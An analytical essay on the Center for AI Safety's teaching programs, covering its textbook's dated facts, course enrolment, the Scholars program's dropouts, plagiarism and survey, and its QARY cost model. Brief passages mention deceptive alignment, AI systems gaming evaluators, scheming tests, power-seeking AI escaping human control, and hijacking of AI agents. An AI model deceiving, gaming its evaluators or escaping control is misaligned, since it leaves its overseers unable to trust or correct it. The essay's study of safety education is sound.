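The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), calls the book's frameworks "time-tested", as does Hendrycks in his introduction. This is fair for many of them. Economists and political scientists have studied the Prisoner's Dilemma for decades, and Robert Axelrod was running computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated game in the 1970s. The accident models come from industries with long records of real accidents. But the moral parliament has no such record as a way of guiding AI, and Hendrycks calls that use speculative. Nor has anyone tested the 33% figure on AI companies, and even an old model can give a wrong answer when used with new assumptions.

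The book's facts have aged faster than its models, as three passages show:

- **OpenAI's structure.** Hendrycks describes OpenAI as a partnership that caps its investors' returns, and recommends that AI companies consider this arrangement. OpenAI gave up the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The change fits his account of competitive pressure, but it weakens his example of a remedy.
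- **National regulation.** His section on national governance discusses standards, liability and taxes in general terms and names no law written for AI. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. Readers now need to know what these laws require as well as what a law could do.
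- **Deceptive models.** Hendrycks puts deceptive alignment and the gaming of AI evaluators under headings marked "tail risk", a term for unlikely but extreme events. A catastrophic treacherous turn may still be a tail risk, but, as OpenAI's tests for scheming show, milder forms of the behaviour are now an ordinary research subject.

The Coursera version is the better starting point for current facts, because Hendrycks covers what AI can do today as well as the major risks and governance strategies.

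### The online course and its students

CAIS first ran a course on the textbook from July to October 2024. CAIS planned for participants to meet online in small groups for nine weeks, with a facilitator, readings and recorded lectures, and then spend four weeks on a project of their own. The course was free and took about five hours a week.

By June 2025 CAIS had taught more than 500 students this way, according to the program manager's message to a mailing list, *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025). That is far more than the 63 who graduated from the Scholars program, but Smith doesn't say how many of the 500 finished, and the Scholars worked at least six times as many hours a week.

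CAIS also recruited from fields that the ML Safety course was unlikely to reach. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited political scientists and scholars of international relations to a round from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. Edson had sent the same mailing list a similar invitation in May for the summer round. This audience suits a book that discusses arms races and treaties at length. There is no public sign of a round that started in 2026.

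Some participants were more technical than the course required. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists the best work from two rounds in 2025, including a method for detecting when an attacker hijacks a group of AI agents and a study of whether China will centralise its computing power. Because these projects were chosen as the best, they are weak evidence about the typical participant. CAIS does not appear to have published completion rates, test results or data on participants' later careers.

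### Reviews, adoption and a rival textbook

The book opens with praise from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger of Cambridge and Boaz Barak of Harvard. Barak recommends it even to readers who disagree with some of the arguments. Publishers print endorsements to help sell books, so they are no substitute for independent reviews, and there seem to be none. A good reviewer might have caught the overstatement about altruistic agents, and might also have considered that Hendrycks writes about how to govern AI companies and, according to Edson, advises two of them, xAI and Scale AI.

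Evidence of adoption is also limited. The clearest case is AISIG, an AI safety group in Groningen, the Netherlands. It taught an AI Safety Fundamentals course to more than 40 students over two years, then switched to the CAIS course for 2024–25 because it covered more kinds of risk. AISIG's *Courses* describes separate technical and governance groups, each with two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week. The University of Groningen was not involved, and no university appears to have announced a for-credit class based on the book.

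The AI Safety Atlas, a rival open-source textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has a better record of outside use. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists a master's class at two leading French institutions, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, with seven two-hour sessions and a project. It also lists ten-day bootcamps and an eight-week international programme, AI Safety Collab, which had 236 participants from more than 30 countries in one round. The list is CeSIA's own and has no data on what students learned, but it shows that other organisations have chosen to teach from the Atlas, while most of the known teaching from Hendrycks's book is by CAIS itself.

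## What the Scholars program's records, survey and cost model show

CAIS has published far more about how the Scholars program went than about the textbook's course. Woodside, who managed the program, wrote an account that covers dropouts and cheating as well as successes. In 2023 CAIS also estimated how much safety research the program would produce per dollar. Anyone could study the same material online for free, so the program was worth its cost only if students benefited enough from the deadlines, help and money it gave them.

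### Ten weeks of classes, papers and office hours

CAIS gave two weeks to machine learning, three to deep learning and three to safety. The optional project ran a week longer than planned, making the program ten weeks long. According to the curriculum handout, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, students who already knew the basics could replace the MIT class with part of a doctoral course from Carnegie Mellon.

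Each week students also discussed less technical material. In the first week they watched a documentary, and CAIS raised every stipend by $4 to cover the cost. By the fifth week they were reading Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on how advanced AI systems might seek power and escape human control. These readings gave the Scholars the detailed arguments about existential risk that the engineer had found missing from the lectures. Woodside later wished he had assigned more counterarguments.

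From the third week students read research papers, starting with standard work on training neural networks and then moving on to safety. At first they only had to summarise each paper, but later they also had to identify a strength or weakness not mentioned in it. This was one of the most popular parts of the program, and one student said it felt like "roleplaying as a researcher".

Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones, and most students went to some. The weekly discussions worked less well. CAIS had too few assistants to lead every small group, and some students were in online breakout rooms where nobody else had a camera on. Woodside concluded that discussions need a facilitator, as AGISF's discussions had.

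### Who dropped out, and why

More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Students could give more than one reason for leaving:

| Reason | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarised | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
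| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by what staff had told them | 2 |
| Not specified | 6 |

Every applicant had ticked a box confirming they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many later told Woodside they had thought that figure was exaggerated. The dropout rate of about 40% is high for a selective program that pays its students, but the work was close to a full-time job.

Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly one in five of those admitted. At least two seemed to have enrolled only for the money, and CAIS expelled them. He found no significant link between cheating and involvement in the effective altruism movement, though he had assumed that people from the movement wouldn't cheat. Struggling students cheated more often. He thought the stipend had probably made the problem worse, and he also blamed his own rules. CAIS had no detailed plagiarism policy at the start, gave few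 extensions and set several assignments for the same day.

Only eight of the dropouts had left over plagiarism, so some of the 19 probably graduated. Students could also resubmit failed work and, eventually, skip two assignments. Graduating is therefore better evidence of persistence than of mastery of the material.

CAIS found that earlier machine learning courses, advanced mathematics and AGISF did not significantly predict students' grades. This is weak evidence that preparation doesn't matter, because the analysis covered only graduates, and students who found the work too hard may already have left. But the same factors also didn't predict who dropped out. These results are consistent with CAIS's view that students didn't need to take AGISF first.

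Gender was the exception: women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. Odds are the number who leave divided by the number who stay, so if 30% of men dropped out, for example, this ratio would mean that about 70% of women did. The more usual 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18. Women probably left at a higher rate, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Staff also had to judge students' gender, because only graduates had reported it.

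Among women, 20% left for personal, family or health reasons and 17% left because of plagiarism, compared with 9% and 5% of men. These percentages fit a group of about 30 women, so 17% would be only about five people. Woodside said he should have followed up more with students who fell behind, especially women. He also recommended giving everyone a few late days to use without explanation, since some students may have dropped out because they didn't think they could get an extension.

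### What graduates said about the program

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey, which CAIS required before it paid the final part of the stipend. Forty-four said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said the opposite. Most said they could not have taken part without the stipend, and five said the money was their main motive.

The answers also show how far the program departed from its plan. Only 47% of graduates worked more than 30 hours a week, and 22% worked 20 hours or less. Deep learning was harder than CAIS had expected, so the safety unit got about two weeks of work instead of three. Woodside recommended dropping the separate machine learning classes to free up time. That seems right, since students spent only about a fifth of their time on the safety course.

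Every graduate answered the survey, but it left out the 41 students who dropped out, who were the most likely to be disappointed. Arb Research, a consultancy, treated missing answers more cautiously when it studied AI Safety Camp, where participants work on research projects in teams. For the most conservative estimate in its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb counted everyone who didn't respond as someone the camp failed to bring into the field. This gives 4 successes out of 249, or 1.6%, though Arb considers 7.9% more realistic. If CAIS counted its dropouts the same way, the share of students who came to see AI safety as more important would fall from 70% to about 42%.

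Even 42% would be a large change if the program caused it, but there was no comparison group. Students who spend a summer studying AI safety may well become more committed to it whoever teaches them. They had also just spent several weeks reading many arguments for taking the risk seriously and few against.

The survey also provides little evidence of whether the material persuades outsiders, such as the sceptical machine learning researchers CAIS hoped to reach. Of the graduates, 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and two thirds had read a book on AI safety. Only about six were new to both fields, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

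The evidence on learning is even weaker. Woodside reported that students mostly did well on a final exam, but he gave no scores, and there was no matching test at the start. Nearly half the graduates had already taken an online machine learning course, and 26% had already used machine learning in a job.

### The missing follow-up

Woodside wrote that the real test would be what graduates went on to do, and that CAIS planned to survey them in spring 2023. CAIS does not appear to have published any results, and there seems to be no other public study of the graduates' careers.

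Another program, MATS, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and has surveyed its former participants about their jobs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three who described their work as advancing AI capabilities, two of them on training new models at Anthropic. A survey on the last day of a course cannot measure what jobs participants take later.

CAIS could still find out what its graduates went on to do. It published their names, and even those who started university in autumn 2022 would normally have finished a four-year degree by now. It also rejected about 350 applicants. Comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out would give a much better idea of what the program changed than asking graduates for their opinion.

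### How CAIS counts a year of research

CAIS had no career data, so it estimated the program's value with a model, published as *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

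Other work counts for more or less than this. A year of a professor's time is worth ten years of a scientist's, while a year from an engineer or a PhD student is worth a tenth of one. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research that CAIS considers irrelevant to safety counts for nothing. For each participant, CAIS calculates:

QARYs = researcher type × ability × the total over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

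It does this once assuming the program runs and once assuming it doesn't. The benefit is the difference between the two.

CAIS starts with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work until year 60, for a career of 58 years. The program leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant, and every other factor stays at 1. The program therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 for all ten, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

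CAIS then replaces these simple assumptions with more realistic ones, a few at a time. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step for the Scholars program and two alternatives: an expensive, active student group at a top university, and a scheme that pays undergraduates to do safety research.

| Assumptions added | Scholars program | Student group | Undergraduate research stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
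| Budget and number of participants | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and research topic | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The model assumes a budget of $330,000 for the Scholars program. An estimate of 190 implies about 55 students, at roughly $6,000 each. The estimate rises to 270 when CAIS allows for the chance that students get into a good PhD program and then find a research job, possibly as a professor. CAIS rates the Scholars' ability at about 0.9 of the average, which lowers the figure, but some of them may work on topics that it values far more than adversarial robustness. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate to 1,000.

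The last step cuts the figure about fiftyfold, mostly because of the time discount. CAIS treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, so a year of work done ten years from now is worth only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of a year done today. In the invented program, this discount alone reduces 58 years of research to the equivalent of 2.9. CAIS's reason is that an early researcher can do more to shape a young field than someone who joins once it is crowded. The opposite view is that the most useful safety work can't be done until AI systems are more advanced. A lower discount would make all the student programs look better but would rarely change their order, because most of their participants would start research at about the same time.

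### How the program compares

On these figures, the student group is about seven times as cost-effective as the Scholars program, and the undergraduate research stipends about 18 times. CAIS says the program did worse mainly because it had only a small effect on the relevance of students' later research. That is plausible, since nine in ten graduates already knew the field or the movement around it, and some of them might have gone into safety anyway. The student group does better partly because it includes PhD students, who will start producing research sooner.

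CAIS also compared the program with paying someone to work on trojans. It estimated that funding a PhD student for five years would produce 35 QARYs per $1 million, and funding a scientist for one year would produce 170. Both comparisons are unfair to the Scholars because CAIS assumed that the PhD student and the scientist were each ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher. Oliver Z of CAIS confirmed this when readers asked why a single year of funding was worth 84 QARYs. If both were of average ability, the figure for the scientist would be about 17, slightly below the program's 19, and the figure for the PhD student would be 3.5. The comparison therefore depends on whether a funder can reliably identify exceptional people in advance.

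### How much the estimates depend on guesswork

CAIS had no career records to put into the model, so it asked people who ran such programs for estimates, then adjusted their answers to make them consistent and to reflect its own staff's views. CAIS says it made most of the assumptions after "a short moment of thought". One reader asked which figures came from evidence and which from CAIS's opinions, which is hard to tell from the published analysis.

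The relevance scores matter most, and they reflect CAIS's own research priorities. If a program moves 10% of its participants from irrelevant topics to one 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the average gain is 10. A sceptic might think that only 1% will switch and that the new topic is no more relevant than adversarial robustness, which would make the average gain 0.01, a thousand times smaller. CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views could differ by this much. Changing every program's relevance figures in proportion would not change how the programs rank, but a critic of CAIS's priorities could well raise the figure for one program and lower it for another.

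CAIS also varied less controversial assumptions, such as running costs and students' job prospects. Only one of these changes altered any program's result by a factor of three or more. This is reassuring about those assumptions, but it doesn't test the assumptions about relevance.

This kind of cost model can produce strange results. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), a companion analysis of events for working researchers, covers a social event at a leading machine learning conference that cost $5,200. The event scored 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 1,500 times as much as the Scholars program. CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and assumed that attending would shift their later research very slightly towards safety. Tiny shifts across many established researchers add up to a large total, and the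 event cost almost nothing per person. CAIS admits in a footnote that asking organisers for their impressions is "not a robust method" for estimating relevance. It recommends comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group.

CAIS's general answer to such criticism is that the model is a starting point for discussion, meant to support decisions without determining them. It said a program with a low score might still be worth running alongside others, and invited people who disagreed to publish their own models. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the estimates, but it also means that the estimate of 19 is not enough to establish whether the Scholars program was worth $330,000. The model also counts only technical research, so a graduate who went into AI policy would add nothing to the total.

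### Why the program ended

In his report, Woodside looked forward to an improved second round, but by July 2023 CAIS described the program as discontinued. CAIS said that Intro to ML Safety had replaced it and would probably be more cost-effective, but gave no estimate for the course. This expectation is consistent with the cost model, because the course paid much smaller stipends and people who already know deep learning are likely to begin research sooner.

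Funding problems may also have contributed to the end of the Scholars program. Its funding came through the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Oliver Z confirmed that a CAIS competition lost its funding in the collapse, but CAIS does not appear to have given lost funding as the reason for ending the program.
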